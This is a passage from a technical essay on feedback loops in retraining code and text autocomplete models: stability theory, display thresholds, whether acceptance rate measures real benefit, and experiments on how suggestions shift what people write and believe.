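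Some operators train a reward model to predict people's reactions, optimize the policy against it, and retrain the reward model on reactions to the new policy. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) treats this cycle as performative prediction and argues that it generally violates ε-sensitivity, because a small change in the reward model can produce a very different policy. This may happen because, in the formula above, even a slight change in reward shifts the log-odds substantially when λ is small.

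### Small updates and limited data

Perdomo and colleagues prove that gradient descent with one step per deployment, which resembles Cursor's small updates, also converges, but under a stricter condition. Even with very small steps, ε must be below γ/(β + γ) instead of γ/β. They left open whether this difference is real or a product of their method. In their simulation of loan applicants, gradient descent converged at low sensitivities even though none of the runs met the condition.

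The two-wordings example also settles without the stricter condition. Suppose each update moves the log-odds a fraction *k* of the way to where a full refit would put them. The remaining distance then shrinks by a factor of 1 − *k*(1 − *b*), which is below 1 for every *b* below 1. With *b* at 0.5, covering 95 per cent of the distance takes 59 deployments when *k* is 0.1, compared with 5 with full refits. On a two-hour cycle, 59 deployments take about five days, so frequent deployment can make up for small steps.

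An operator has to decide how many training steps to take between deployments. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) compares deploying after every training example with taking many steps on data from one deployed model before deploying again. Under the usual assumptions, immediate deployment converges at the same rate as ordinary stochastic gradient descent on data that don't react to the model. In the experiments, immediate deployment generally did better than waiting when the model had only a weak effect on the data.

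This guarantee is weaker for neural networks. *Stochastic Optimization Schemes for Performative Prediction with Nonconvex Loss* (Li and Wai, 2024) shows that gradient steps lead only to an approximately stationary model, one whose average gradient on the data it induces is close to zero. The remaining error is proportional to ε when the operator deploys after every step, and to ε² when the operator takes enough steps between deployments. Updates nearly stop at such a model, but another model may fit the same data better. Retraining from scratch could therefore produce a different model, so a loop that looks settled under small updates may not be performatively stable.

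The results for full retraining also assume unlimited data. With a finite sample, Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining gets within a chosen distance of the stable model and stays there if εβ/γ is below one half and each round uses enough examples. The required number grows exponentially with the dimension of the data. With 20 dimensions, halving the distance takes about a million times as many examples, so the guarantee is useless for text.

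The two-wordings model needs far less data because it only has to estimate one probability. Suppose each round supplies 1,000 texts in which users chose between A and B. With *b* at 0.5, the model's probability for A typically varies at random between about 58 and 62 per cent. With *b* at 0.9, it typically varies between about 86 and 90 per cent. In log-odds, the second range is three times as wide as the first, partly because strong feedback carries each round's sampling error into later rounds. Common phrases appear often enough to keep these errors small, but a rare function name might appear only a few times per round.

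### Reusing data from earlier rounds

Operators can also train on data from several past rounds. Khorsandi and colleagues find that this leaves the set of stable models unchanged. By their analysis, averaging the data from the last two rounds extends the guarantee for prediction-based retraining from ratios below 1 to ratios below about 1.155. In their credit-scoring simulation, training on two rounds of data instead of one nearly halved the change in loss after each deployment, especially early on. Adding more rounds helped less and less, while memory use and training time grew in proportion to the number of rounds. They also show that no weighting of past rounds can improve on Perdomo and colleagues' factor of εβ/γ by more than half in the worst case.

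Averaging helps most when the loop overshoots, because the errors of successive rounds then partly cancel. If users push back against the model and *b* is −0.9, averaging two rounds lowers the factor by which the distance shrinks, from 0.9 to about 0.67. With positive feedback, every step goes in the same direction, so older data slow the model down. The sequence 0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.35 becomes 0, 0.2, 0.25, 0.31, and the factor rises from 0.5 to about 0.64. The limit on *b* also stays at 1. Since autocomplete mostly encourages people to write what it suggests, averaging will probably slow its convergence more often than speed it up.

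Retraining can settle much more slowly when the operator keeps all past data. Hardt considers a language model whose operator adds equal amounts of reference data and text generated by the current model in each round. If the operator trains only on the latest additions, the model's distance from the reference distribution halves every round. If the operator keeps everything, each new batch is a smaller share of the total, and the distance falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of rounds. Reducing the distance tenfold then takes about a hundred times as many rounds, whereas training only on the latest additions takes about four more rounds. Discarding old data avoids this delay but leaves fewer examples to average out random errors.

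## What happens when suggestions influence users strongly?

In the two-wordings example, retraining settles for any feedback strength *b* between −1 and 1. If *b* is 1.2, any change in the model's log-odds changes users' log-odds by 1.2 times as much. Users' own leaning *s* is still 0.2, so 55 per cent would choose A unaided. The equation *h* = 0.2 + 1.2*h* still has exactly one fixed point, *h* = −1. A model with these log-odds gives A a probability of 27 per cent, and its suggestions lead the same share of users to choose A. The only stable model therefore gives B the higher probability, although most users would choose A unaided.

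Retraining moves away from this model because each round multiplies the distance from −1 by 1.2. A model that starts at 0 goes to 0.2, 0.44, 0.73 and 1.07, and after ten rounds more than 99 per cent of users write A. A model that starts slightly below −1 drifts the other way until almost everyone writes B. In practice, some people ignore every suggestion, so the drift stops earlier and the loop can have several stable outcomes.

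Hardt's two-round calculation works even here. The updates of 0.2 and 0.24 give a *b* of 1.2, from which an operator could work out the fixed point, −1, and deploy it directly. But the model would not stay there. If sampling error put it at −0.95, ten rounds of retraining would increase the error from 0.05 to 0.31.

### Searching for a stable model

With many parameters, even finding a stable model can be infeasible. The theorem of Perdomo and colleagues guarantees convergence when εβ/γ is below 1. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that above this threshold, finding even an approximately stable model is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, though finding one may be hard, and PPAD-complete problems are the hardest in the class. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a general game, a set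 of strategies from which no player can gain by changing only their own, is also PPAD-complete. A fast algorithm for either problem would yield one for the other, and none is known.

The result holds even with a quadratic loss and data that shift linearly with the model. The two-wordings example is also linear but can be solved in one line. The hard cases have many interacting parameters, each confined to an interval. If an operator caps the model's log-odds at 4 in either direction, users' log-odds at the upper cap are 5 and the best permitted fit is again 4, so the cap is stable. The lower cap is stable for the same reason, and −1 remains stable in between. With 20 interacting preferences, each at one of its caps or in between, there are about 3.5 billion combinations. Linear equations give the answer once the right combination is known, but no known method finds that combination quickly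 in every case.

In the proof, the data almost repeat the deployed model, with a small correction to each parameter that depends on the other parameters. Each parameter behaves like a player with two actions. It is at one cap or the other when the correction pushes it there, and can be in between only when the correction is zero. The corrections can be very small. With parameters between 0 and 1 and a tolerance of 0.001, the hard cases include ratios as low as about 1.07. Efficient methods exist for ratios closer to 1.

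Anagnostides and colleagues also show that, when the response need not be linear, any method that learns only by submitting models and seeing what retraining returns can need a number of trials that grows exponentially with the number of parameters, however much computing power the operator has. These results rely on worst cases built to be hard. They rule out any fast method that works for every possible response (unless PPAD problems turn out to be easy), but an operator may still find a stable model if users respond in a simple way.

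### What a penalty preserves

A penalty on large parameters increases the curvature γ and can bring the ratio back below 1, but Anagnostides and colleagues warn that the penalty may eliminate the meaningful equilibria. Hardt works out what remains of the model-independent stable signal, *s* in the running example.

Hardt's derivation uses squared error. Suppose that users' outcomes average *s* + *bh*<sub>t</sub> while model *h*<sub>t</sub> is live. Apart from a constant, the next model minimizes

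$$(h-s-b\,h_t)^2+\delta h^2,$$

where δ is the weight of the penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives the update, and setting *h*<sub>t+1</sub> equal to *h*<sub>t</sub> gives its fixed point:

$$h_{t+1}=\frac{s+b\,h_t}{1+\delta},\qquad h_\delta=\frac{s}{1+\delta-b}.$$

Each round multiplies the distance to the fixed point by *b*/(1 + δ), so with positive feedback, retraining converges whenever δ is greater than *b* − 1. Autocomplete models usually train with cross-entropy, where the same penalty gives a more complicated equation. An operator can still get the exact recursion above by dividing the fitted log-odds by 1 + δ before deployment.

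With *s* at 0.2 and *b* at 1.2, any δ above 0.2 is enough:

| Penalty δ | Model's stable log-odds | Model's probability of A | Users who write A |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.25 | 4.00 | 98% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 66% | 73% |
| 1.2 | 0.20 | 55% | 61% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 52% | 57% |

A now stays ahead, in line with users' own leaning, but the size of its lead depends on the penalty. When δ equals *b*, the model's log-odds match users' own leaning. Even then, 61 per cent of users write A instead of 55, because the suggestions still influence them. The penalized model also underestimates how many people write A. Retraining without the penalty would change the model, so the penalized model is not performatively stable for the original loss.

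If *b* is the same in every context, the model's log-odds at the fixed point are users' own leanings multiplied by 1/(1 + δ − *b*). This changes the absolute values but keeps the direction of the vector they form across contexts, so a leaning that is twice as strong in one context as in another stays twice as strong. In Hardt's example, clicks on a platform depend 90 per cent on how prominently it displays an item and 10 per cent on the item's quality, yet retraining still ends up ranking items by quality.

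If the feedback varies, the factor varies and the ranking can change. Suppose users' leaning towards A is 0.4 in code comments, where *b* is 0.2, and 0.2 in commit messages, where *b* is 0.9. Without a penalty, the stable log-odds are 0.5 for comments and 2 for commit messages, which reverses the order. An editor that offered A where the model gave it the highest probability would favour the context where users want it less. With a δ of 1, the log-odds are 0.22 and 0.18, and the original order returns. A heavy penalty makes the factors more alike, but it also pushes the log-odds close to zero. Feedback is likely to vary in practice, because *b* depends on how often the suggestion appears.

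Suggestions in one context can also influence what people write in another. A large enough penalty still makes retraining converge in Hardt's linear model, but the direction generally changes as well.

Hardt also analyses normalization, which rescales the whole list to a fixed length after each fit. With normalization, retraining converges to the direction of the stable signal however strong the positive feedback is, if that feedback is equal in all contexts. Each round multiplies the tangent of half the angle between model and signal by at most *b*/(*a* + *b*), where *a* is the signal's strength. If *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 1.2, a model that starts at a right angle to the signal comes within 10 degrees of it in at most 16 rounds.

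The theorem excludes a model that starts in exactly the opposite direction. Such a start is very unlikely with many contexts, but with only one context, the normalized log-odds can only be 1 or −1. A model that starts at −1 produces 0.2 − 1.2 = −1, so it always favors B.

Knowing which of A and B is more likely is enough to choose between them, but a display threshold requires accurate probabilities. An operator that uses a penalty or normalization would have to correct the predictions before applying the threshold.

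### Adding text that the model did not influence

Reference data can also stabilize a strong loop. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) shows that if a share α of each round's data is independent of the model, the factor in the convergence theorem falls from εβ/γ to (1 − α)εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is 1.2, more than one sixth of the data must be reference data to bring the factor below 1. If the reference data change over time, the stable model changes with them. Retraining on the latest round can follow gradual changes but does badly when the data fluctuate rapidly.

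In the running example, suppose that a fifth of the training texts come from people who write without suggestions. With *b* still at 1.2, retraining settles on a model that gives A a probability of about 81 per cent. If the share is a half, the probability is about 62 per cent. Neither loop runs away, but both settle above the 55 per cent who prefer A unaided.

For language models that train only on the latest mixture of human and generated text, the halving per round described earlier is one case of a general formula from Hardt. Let *P*\* be the distribution of human text, *P*<sub>t</sub> the current model's distribution and λ the generated share. Minimizing cross-entropy reproduces the mixture, so

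$$P_{t+1}=(1-\lambda)P^*+\lambda P_t,\qquad P_t-P^*=\lambda^t(P_0-P^*).$$

Even if 90 per cent of the text is generated, the distance from human text falls tenfold in 22 rounds. Here the model recovers the actual probabilities as well as the direction, because sampling reproduces the model's probabilities without exaggerating the differences between them. An autocomplete loop would behave this way if the editor sampled its suggestions from the model and a fixed share of users accepted whatever appeared, but not if the editor always showed the most likely wording.

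The model still converges to human text, though slowly, if the share of human text shrinks over time as 1/*t*. If the share shrinks as 1/*t*², the total contribution of human text is too small to ever fully remove the first model's influence.

If the operator keeps all old data, and each round adds *r* units of human text and *g* units of generated text, the distance falls roughly as

$$t^{-r/(r+g)}.$$

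When half of each addition is human text, the distance shrinks at the square-root rate described earlier. If only 10 per cent is human text, the exponent is −0.1, and reducing the distance tenfold takes ten billion times as many rounds, too many for an operator to rely on this loop to converge.

### Display thresholds

The convergence results above assume that users' behaviour changes gradually with the model. A display threshold can violate that assumption. Suppose an editor shows a completion only if its predicted chance of acceptance is at least 25 per cent. A tiny update can raise the prediction from 24.9 to 25.1 per cent, and the share of users who write that completion might then jump from 5 to 20 per cent. No finite sensitivity ε allows a jump of fixed size after an arbitrarily small update, so the weak-influence theorem doesn't apply. The problem may be less severe over millions of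 contexts, since a small update moves only a few across the threshold.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* gives an example in which such a jump makes the prediction alternate between 0 and 1. An autocomplete version might involve a function name that programmers always misspell unless the editor completes it. The model predicts the chance of a misspelling, and the editor shows the completion if the prediction is above one half. If the model predicts 0, the editor hides the completion, everyone misspells the name, and retraining on the latest data raises the prediction to 1. The editor then shows the completion, nobody misspells the name, and retraining returns the prediction to 0, so the cycle repeats forever. No prediction is stable, because everyone misspells the name when the prediction is one half or lower, and nobody does when it is higher.

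The result changes if each new model trains on all the data so far. With squared error, the best prediction is the average of past outcomes. If programmers misspell the name in the first round, the next predictions are 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5, 1/2 and so on. They approach 1/2, but the editor still alternates between showing the completion and hiding it.

### Stable mixtures

Regret measures how much better an operator could have done with a single fixed model. It is the total loss of the deployed models minus the total loss of the best fixed model on the same data:

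$$\mathrm{Regret}_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell(z_t;\theta_t)-\min_{\theta}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell(z_t;\theta).$$

An algorithm has no regret if this difference divided by the number of rounds *T* goes to zero as *T* grows, for any sequence of data. In the misspelling example, the alternating predictions 0 and 1 are always wrong by 1, so their average squared error is 1. A constant prediction of one half would have had an error of 1/4 on the same data, so the regret grows by 3/4 per round. Training on all past data brings the average error down to about 1/4, so the average regret goes to zero.

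The paper's main theorem is about the uniform mixture of the *T* deployed models, where the operator picks one at random for each prediction. A mixture is stable if no single model would have a lower average loss on the data that the mixture induces. For any no-regret algorithm, the uniform mixture is within Regret<sub>T</sub>/*T* of being stable, averaged over the random data. This holds however people respond to the models, even if their behavior jumps suddenly.

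The proof compares the deployed models with any fixed alternative. The regret bound limits how much better the alternative can do on average on the observed data. These data differ from the expected data only by random errors, which average out to zero because the operator chooses each model before its data arrive. The argument needs no assumption about users because a no-regret guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the data after seeing the model.

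Retraining on all past data is a no-regret method when the loss is strongly convex, while gradient descent only requires the loss to be convex. In the misspelling example, the mixture is guaranteed to be within about 0.06 of stability after 100 rounds of retraining on all past data.

The threshold creates another difficulty because the editor receives no acceptance label for a suggestion it hides. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that retraining only on the observed labels can undermine convergence.

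A stable mixture is a much weaker result than a single stable model. In the misspelling example, about half the models in the mixture show the completion and the rest do not. None of them is stable alone, so the operator has to keep randomizing among them, and the same programmer sees the completion only some of the time. A mixture can also be stable even when users' choices are badly distorted. In the running example with log-odds capped at 4, a mixture that always uses the upper cap is stable, although 99 per cent of users write A and only 55 per cent prefer it.

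Farina and Perdomo (2026) show in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* that averaging the parameters of the models in a slightly stronger kind of stable mixture gives a single stable model if εβ/γ is at most 1, but is not guaranteed to do so above 1. They also show that convexity is essential by constructing a problem with a non-convex loss in which every mixture falls short of stability by at least 1/4. A neural network's loss is not convex in its weights, so these results don't guarantee that retraining a large autocomplete model produces a stable mixture.

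Algorithms for finding a stable mixture of models are better suited to a small display filter than to a large model. Farina and Perdomo give an algorithm for convex losses that uses the data from each deployment to rule out part of the remaining range of parameters, then calculates each deployed model's weight in the mixture. It needs roughly *d* log(1/*e*) deployments to come within a tolerance *e* of stability, where *d* is the number of parameters. For a filter with 11 weights, like the one in Copilot in 2022, and a tolerance of 0.01, this is about 50, ignoring constants and smaller factors. For gradient descent with general convex losses, the guarantee requires a number of deployments that grows as 1/*e*², which is 10,000 at the same tolerance, again ignoring constants. Both algorithms would be impractical for a model with billions of parameters if every deployment had to reach real users.

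The theorem in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* also covers several operators whose models jointly influence the data. If each operator uses a no-regret algorithm, their history of joint deployments forms a stable mixture, in which no operator could lower its average loss by switching alone to one fixed model. Earlier convergence results required the operators' combined influence to be small, which is harder to satisfy with more operators. The mixture result has no such limit, but it holds only if the operators draw their models together from the same past round, rather than each picking independently from its own past models.

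The data may also depend on every model deployed so far, for example if users keep habits from earlier versions. In that case, the guarantee is that the average loss across the whole sequence of models comes close to that of the best fixed model on the data that the sequence produced. If the operator had deployed that fixed model from the start, users might have formed different habits and produced different data, so the comparison doesn't show which model would have been best to deploy.

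## Is a stable model a good one?

When the retraining loop has settled, the operator knows only that retraining on the latest data would return the same model. A developer may also want the lowest possible loss after accounting for the model's effect on the data, which only the performative optimum achieves. Users want suggestions that save them time or improve their text. A model can meet any one of these standards without meeting the others.

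### Lower loss through more predictable users

Performative risk is a model's average loss on the data that the model itself induces:

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

The parameters θ appear twice, in the loss and in the distribution, and the performative optimum takes both into account.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends on a feature *X*, either 1 or −1, and on the model's prediction. For autocomplete, let *X* be 1 in code comments and −1 in commit messages. The model predicts that users will write wording A with probability 1/2 + θ*X*, and they actually write it with probability

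$$\tfrac12+\mu X+\varepsilon\theta X.$$

Here μ is the strength of users' own preference, measured in probability instead of log-odds, and ε is the strength of the feedback. Let both be 0.2. With a neutral model (θ = 0), 70 per cent of users write A in comments and 30 per cent write it in commit messages.

If predictions had no influence, the best θ would be μ, or 0.2. With influence, retraining settles where the prediction matches the outcome it causes, so θ = μ + εθ and the stable point is μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25. For squared error, the performative risk works out as

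$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\tfrac14-2\mu\theta+(1-2\varepsilon)\theta^2,$$

which is lowest at μ/(1 − 2ε), or about 0.333.

| Model | θ | Predicted share writing A in comments | Actual share | Squared loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Best without influence | 0.2 | 70% | 74% | 0.1940 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Performative optimum | 0.333 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

The stable model's probabilities are exactly right, and its remaining loss comes from the uncertainty of individual choices. The optimum overstates the probability of the likelier wording in each context, which adds 0.0044 to its loss. But this also leads more users to choose that wording, which makes their choices easier to predict and lowers the loss by 0.0086.

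Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, fitting the current data better, from steering, moving the data to where prediction is easier. On the data that the stable model induces, the optimum would have a loss of 0.1944, worse than the stable model's, so the optimum's whole advantage comes from steering. The same is true at any stable point, because no other model fits the current data better, and a model can therefore achieve a lower performative risk only by changing what users do.

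More predictable users are not necessarily better off. If A and B are interchangeable, someone who switches to A gains nothing, and someone who had a reason to prefer B loses a little. Performative risk can even be lower when distortion is severe. In the earlier example with *b* at 0.9, feedback raised A's share from 55 to 88 per cent. The stable model's cross-entropy is about 0.37, compared with 0.69 for a perfect model of users who ignored suggestions.

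An operator would also struggle to find the optimum, because they can't tell from one model's data how users would respond to another. Perdomo and colleagues also show that performative risk can be concave, with its lowest values at the edges of the permitted range, even when their theorem guarantees that retraining converges.

### How far a stable model can be from the optimum

Perdomo and colleagues prove that the two kinds of model are close together when users respond weakly. If the loss changes by at most *L* per unit of change in the data, then

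$$\|\theta_{\mathrm{PO}}-\theta_{\mathrm{PS}}\|\le\frac{2L\varepsilon}{\gamma},$$

where ε is the sensitivity and γ the curvature from the convergence theorem.

To prove the bound, let *d* be the distance between the stable model and the optimum. The stable model is the best fit to the data it induces, so by strong convexity the optimum's loss on that data is higher than the stable model's by at least γ*d*²/2. Switching to the data that the optimum induces can lower the optimum's loss by at most *L*ε*d*. The optimum's loss on its own data can't exceed the stable model's loss on its own data, so *L*ε*d* must be at least γ*d*²/2, and therefore *d* is at most 2*L*ε/γ.

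In the coin example, γ is 2 and *L* is at most 2 for θ between 0 and 1, so the bound is 0.4. The actual distance is 0.083. The bound applies to every stable model and every optimum, even when retraining never reaches a stable model. However, it requires the loss to be strongly convex in the model's weights, which is not true for neural networks.

A small distance means only that the stable model is nearly optimal under the developer's loss. Suppose a display filter predicts almost perfectly which suggestions users will accept. Its loss is close to zero, so no other filter could do much better. The loss would be the same even if half of the accepted suggestions wasted people's time.

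### What a suggestion is worth in time

Mozannar and colleagues define the benefit of a code suggestion as the time it saves. Let *p* be the chance that the programmer accepts it. The expected benefit is

$$u=t_{\text{write}}-\bigl(t_{\text{verify}}+p\,t_{\text{edit}}+(1-p)\,t_{\text{rewrite}}\bigr)-t_{\text{wait}}.$$

The first term is the time it takes to write the code with no suggestion. Every programmer who sees the suggestion spends time verifying it, then either accepts it and may have to edit it, or rejects it and writes the code themselves. Waiting time counts only if the programmer pauses for the suggestion.

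Suppose that a rejected suggestion neither helps nor hinders, so *t*<sub>rewrite</sub> equals *t*<sub>write</sub>. The formula then simplifies to

$$u=p\,(t_{\text{write}}-t_{\text{edit}})-t_{\text{verify}}-t_{\text{wait}}.$$

If editing takes less time than writing, the benefit is zero at the break-even probability

$$p^*=\frac{t_{\text{verify}}+t_{\text{wait}}}{t_{\text{write}}-t_{\text{edit}}}.$$

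This is the time-saving display threshold introduced earlier. In that example, where the threshold was 25 per cent, the 12 seconds saved could be 14 seconds of writing avoided minus 2 seconds spent editing.

An accepted suggestion can still waste time. Suppose a programmer could write a short loop in 20 seconds, but instead spends 6 seconds waiting for a suggestion and reading it, accepts it, and spends another 16 seconds correcting it. The loop has taken 22 seconds. Correcting the suggestion is only 4 seconds faster than writing the loop, so the break-even probability of acceptance is 6/4, or 150 per cent, and even certain acceptance wouldn't justify showing the suggestion. The log still contains an acceptance, for which Cursor's simplified reward would give the full 0.75.

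A rejected suggestion can also be useful. *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion* (De Moor, van Deursen and Izadi, 2024) gives the example of a suggestion that has the wrong arguments but reminds a programmer of a function's name. If rejected suggestions save 2 seconds of writing on average, the threshold in the 25 per cent example falls to 10 per cent. If they distract the programmer and add 2 seconds, it rises to about 36 per cent. The right threshold therefore depends partly on what happens after a rejection, which the acceptance label does not record.

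Operators can't easily replace acceptance with this formula, because even Mozannar and colleagues' best model explained only 13 per cent of the variation in verification time. Time is also only part of the benefit. The 11 developers at the bank BNY Mellon interviewed for *Beyond the Commit* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) also cared about frustration, whether they were still building expertise and a sense of ownership, and how easily colleagues could review the code.

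### Does acceptance track benefit?

Much of the case for acceptance as a metric rests on a survey of Copilot users in early 2022. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler et al., 2022) matched 2,047 responses to four weeks of usage data and averaged each respondent's ratings of statements such as "I complete tasks faster when using GitHub Copilot" into a productivity score. Acceptance rate had the highest correlation with this score of any measure tested, at 0.24. The correlation was only 0.06 for the share of accepted suggestions still unchanged after 30 seconds, and zero for the share unchanged after ten minutes.

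That result counts against the intuitive view that a suggestion is good only if it stays in the code. Ziegler and colleagues argue that a rough template can help more than a correct but obvious line, even if the programmer rewrites most of the template. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) reviews the evidence and reports that other surveys have also generally found that developers who accept more suggestions feel more productive.

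Still, a correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation in the score. It was also measured across people, while an operator choosing between models needs to know whether the model with more acceptances helps the same people more. Developers who like the tool may accept more suggestions and rate it higher. Jiang and colleagues found that past acceptance is associated with present acceptance, which is consistent with this. In Ziegler and colleagues' data, US users accepted 23.5 per cent of suggestions at weekends and 21.2 per cent during weekday working hours. The difference mostly reflected who was programming and whether they were working at their usual times.

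*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared models directly. Its 243 participants, most of them students, solved programming tasks for 35 minutes with no AI, with autocomplete or with a chat assistant. The time differences below combine autocomplete and chat, and are relative to the no-AI average of 400 seconds per task.

| Model | Suggestions accepted | Helpfulness rating out of 10 | Difference in time per task |
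|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5 | 15% | 5.1 | −78 seconds |
| CodeLlama-7b | 9% | 4.2 | +10 seconds |
| CodeLlama-34b | 5% | 3.3 | −64 seconds |

The models ranked in the same order by acceptance as by helpfulness ratings, but in a different order by time saved. An operator relying on acceptance would have preferred CodeLlama-7b to CodeLlama-34b, although people were faster with CodeLlama-34b. Participants often complained that CodeLlama-34b's suggestions ignored the surrounding code or were in the wrong programming language, but the suggestions they accepted from it stayed in the code more often than those they accepted from CodeLlama-7b.

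In this experiment, persistence matched time saved better than acceptance did, whereas in the Copilot survey, acceptance better matched how productive people felt. The two results are compatible because feeling productive and finishing sooner are different outcomes. But the experiment is small, with about 25 to 35 people using each version of a model. The difference in acceptance between the two CodeLlama models was not statistically significant, and GPT-3.5's time difference was the only significant one in the table.

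*Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* reports that the JetBrains display filters mentioned earlier raised acceptance rates by 33 to 48 per cent in three programming languages, while the share of code that came from completions fell by 10 to 14 per cent. None of these falls was statistically significant on its own, but there was no sign that completions were contributing more code. A filter can raise the acceptance rate just by removing suggestions from the denominator, so the rate alone can't show whether the benefit of fewer interruptions outweighs the loss of useful suggestions.

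Even if acceptance reliably measured how people feel about a tool, feelings are an uncertain guide to time saved. Chen and colleagues also surveyed 2,989 developers at BNY Mellon, of whom 86 per cent were satisfied with Copilot. Yet about 60 per cent estimated that it saved them less than an hour a week. The correlation between satisfaction and estimated time savings was 0.34. Nearly 400 people were very satisfied but reported saving no more than half an hour, while over 100 reported saving at least two hours and were neutral or dissatisfied.

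Those savings were the developers' own estimates, which can be badly wrong. In a 2025 trial by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, 16 experienced developers took 19 per cent longer with AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them about 20 per cent faster. That result is now dated. METR (2026) judged in February that AI was probably speeding developers up more than in early 2025, but could not say by how much, partly because many developers declined to join a study that required them to do some work without AI. Murphy-Hill and colleagues found that Microsoft engineers who adopted command-line coding agents merged about 24 per cent more pull requests than they otherwise would have.

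Such gains come from a different kind of tool, so we can't infer from them whether accepting an autocomplete suggestion saves time. People's estimates of the gains also remain doubtful. In METR's May 2026 survey, respondents estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work in March 2026, on average. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier gap between perceived and actual productivity.

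Ziegler and colleagues consider acceptance useful for comparing small changes to a model, but they warn against optimizing it blindly. They point out that developers with a faulty Tab key might accept 80 per cent of suggestions by accident and be no more productive. A model can also raise its acceptance rate by offering shorter suggestions. A correlation between acceptance and productivity that was measured before acceptance was optimized may therefore weaken once a retraining loop rewards it. The loop could still reach a stable model, but one that is good at getting suggestions accepted without making developers more productive.

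## How strongly do suggestions change what people write and accept?

The two-wordings example uses invented feedback strengths, ranging from −0.9 to 1.2. Whether a real loop settles, and how far from users' own leaning, depends on the real strengths. An operator can't work them out from an acceptance log, because the log doesn't record what users would have written without suggestions. Experiments avoid this problem by randomly choosing which suggestions each person sees, so any systematic difference between the groups must come from the suggestions.

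### Experiments on writers

In *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing*, Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2020) had 109 people each caption twelve photographs on a touchscreen keyboard. Each person wrote four captions with three suggested words always visible, four with no suggestions, and four with suggestions shown only when the model's confidence was high. A word counted as predictable if the keyboard would have suggested it before the writer typed its first letter. Arnold and colleagues applied this test to all the captions, including those written without suggestions, so it measures the text rather than how people entered it.

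| Suggestions | Predictable words per caption | Unpredictable words per caption | Share predictable |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Never shown | 7.9 | 6.7 | 55% |
| Shown only when confident | 7.5 | 5.8 | 57% |
| Always shown | 8.3 | 5.6 | 61% |

Captions written with suggestions always visible contained about one fewer unpredictable word than captions written without them. The increase in predictable words was small enough to be due to chance. A threshold set to hide about half of the suggestions removed only a quarter of the effect on unpredictable words, and even that reduction could be due to chance. An operator therefore can't assume that showing half as many suggestions halves the feedback.

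The experiment may overstate how much people use suggestions, because the 48 participants who ignored them in a practice round were encouraged to repeat it and use them. On the other hand, ghost text is usually several words long, and longer suggestions seem to have more influence. In a doctoral dissertation, Arnold (2020) found that suggesting phrases made writing more predictable than suggesting single words did, and that positively slanted phrases led people to write more positively.

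Suggestions change the opinions people express as well as their wording. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. One group wrote alone. A second received suggestions from GPT-3 with hidden instructions to argue that social media is good, and a third from GPT-3 with hidden instructions to argue that it is bad. Independent judges then labelled each sentence. People writing alone argued that social media is good in 28 per cent of their sentences and bad in 38 per cent. People who received suggestions favouring one side were about twice as likely to argue that side as people writing alone. On a scale from −1 (bad) to 1 (good), each model moved the average opinion in the text by about 0.29, or half a standard deviation.

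Convenience explains part of this shift, which was 0.38 among people who finished in under 160 seconds but still 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes. In a survey afterwards, 45 per cent of those who had used the favourable model said that social media is good for society, compared with 35 per cent of the control group. The models shifted attitudes by about a fifth of a standard deviation in each direction, less than half as much as they shifted the text.

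*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two later experiments by several of the same researchers. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing. Some wrote unaided, some had suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favoured the tests, and some read a list of the model's arguments before writing. The suggestions moved attitudes by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, more than the list did. The second experiment used GPT-4, covered four other topics and recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks in advance. Attitudes again moved towards the model's side, and warning people about the bias made no difference.

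About 30 per cent of participants in the first experiment accepted no suggestions, and their attitudes shifted too. An acceptance log would contain only rejections for these people. However, because they chose not to accept anything, the comparison between them and the control group is no longer randomised. For example, people who already agreed with the model may have felt less need for its help. The shift was also measured in survey answers, which may not match what people would type next. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that roughly three-quarters of those who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", so user complaints are unlikely to alert an operator to such a bias.

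Self-selection is a bigger problem in the widely noticed *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, March 2026). The study randomly assigned 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, 45 without a language model and 55 with one they could prompt as they liked. The proportion of essays that took neither side was 68.9 per cent higher among heavy users of the model than in the control group. But only 27 of the 55 were heavy users, and they chose how much to use the model. People with no firm view on the question may be more willing to let a model write the essay, and might have written a neutral one anyway.

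Only the comparison between all 55 participants given access to the model and the control group is randomized. Abdulhai and colleagues found that the lighter users' essays resembled the control group's in content. If they were also neutral as often, the average effect of access would be an increase of about a third, half the headline figure. The model was a chat assistant, which can write a whole essay on request, so the result is weak evidence about the size of autocomplete's effect.

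### Willingness to accept

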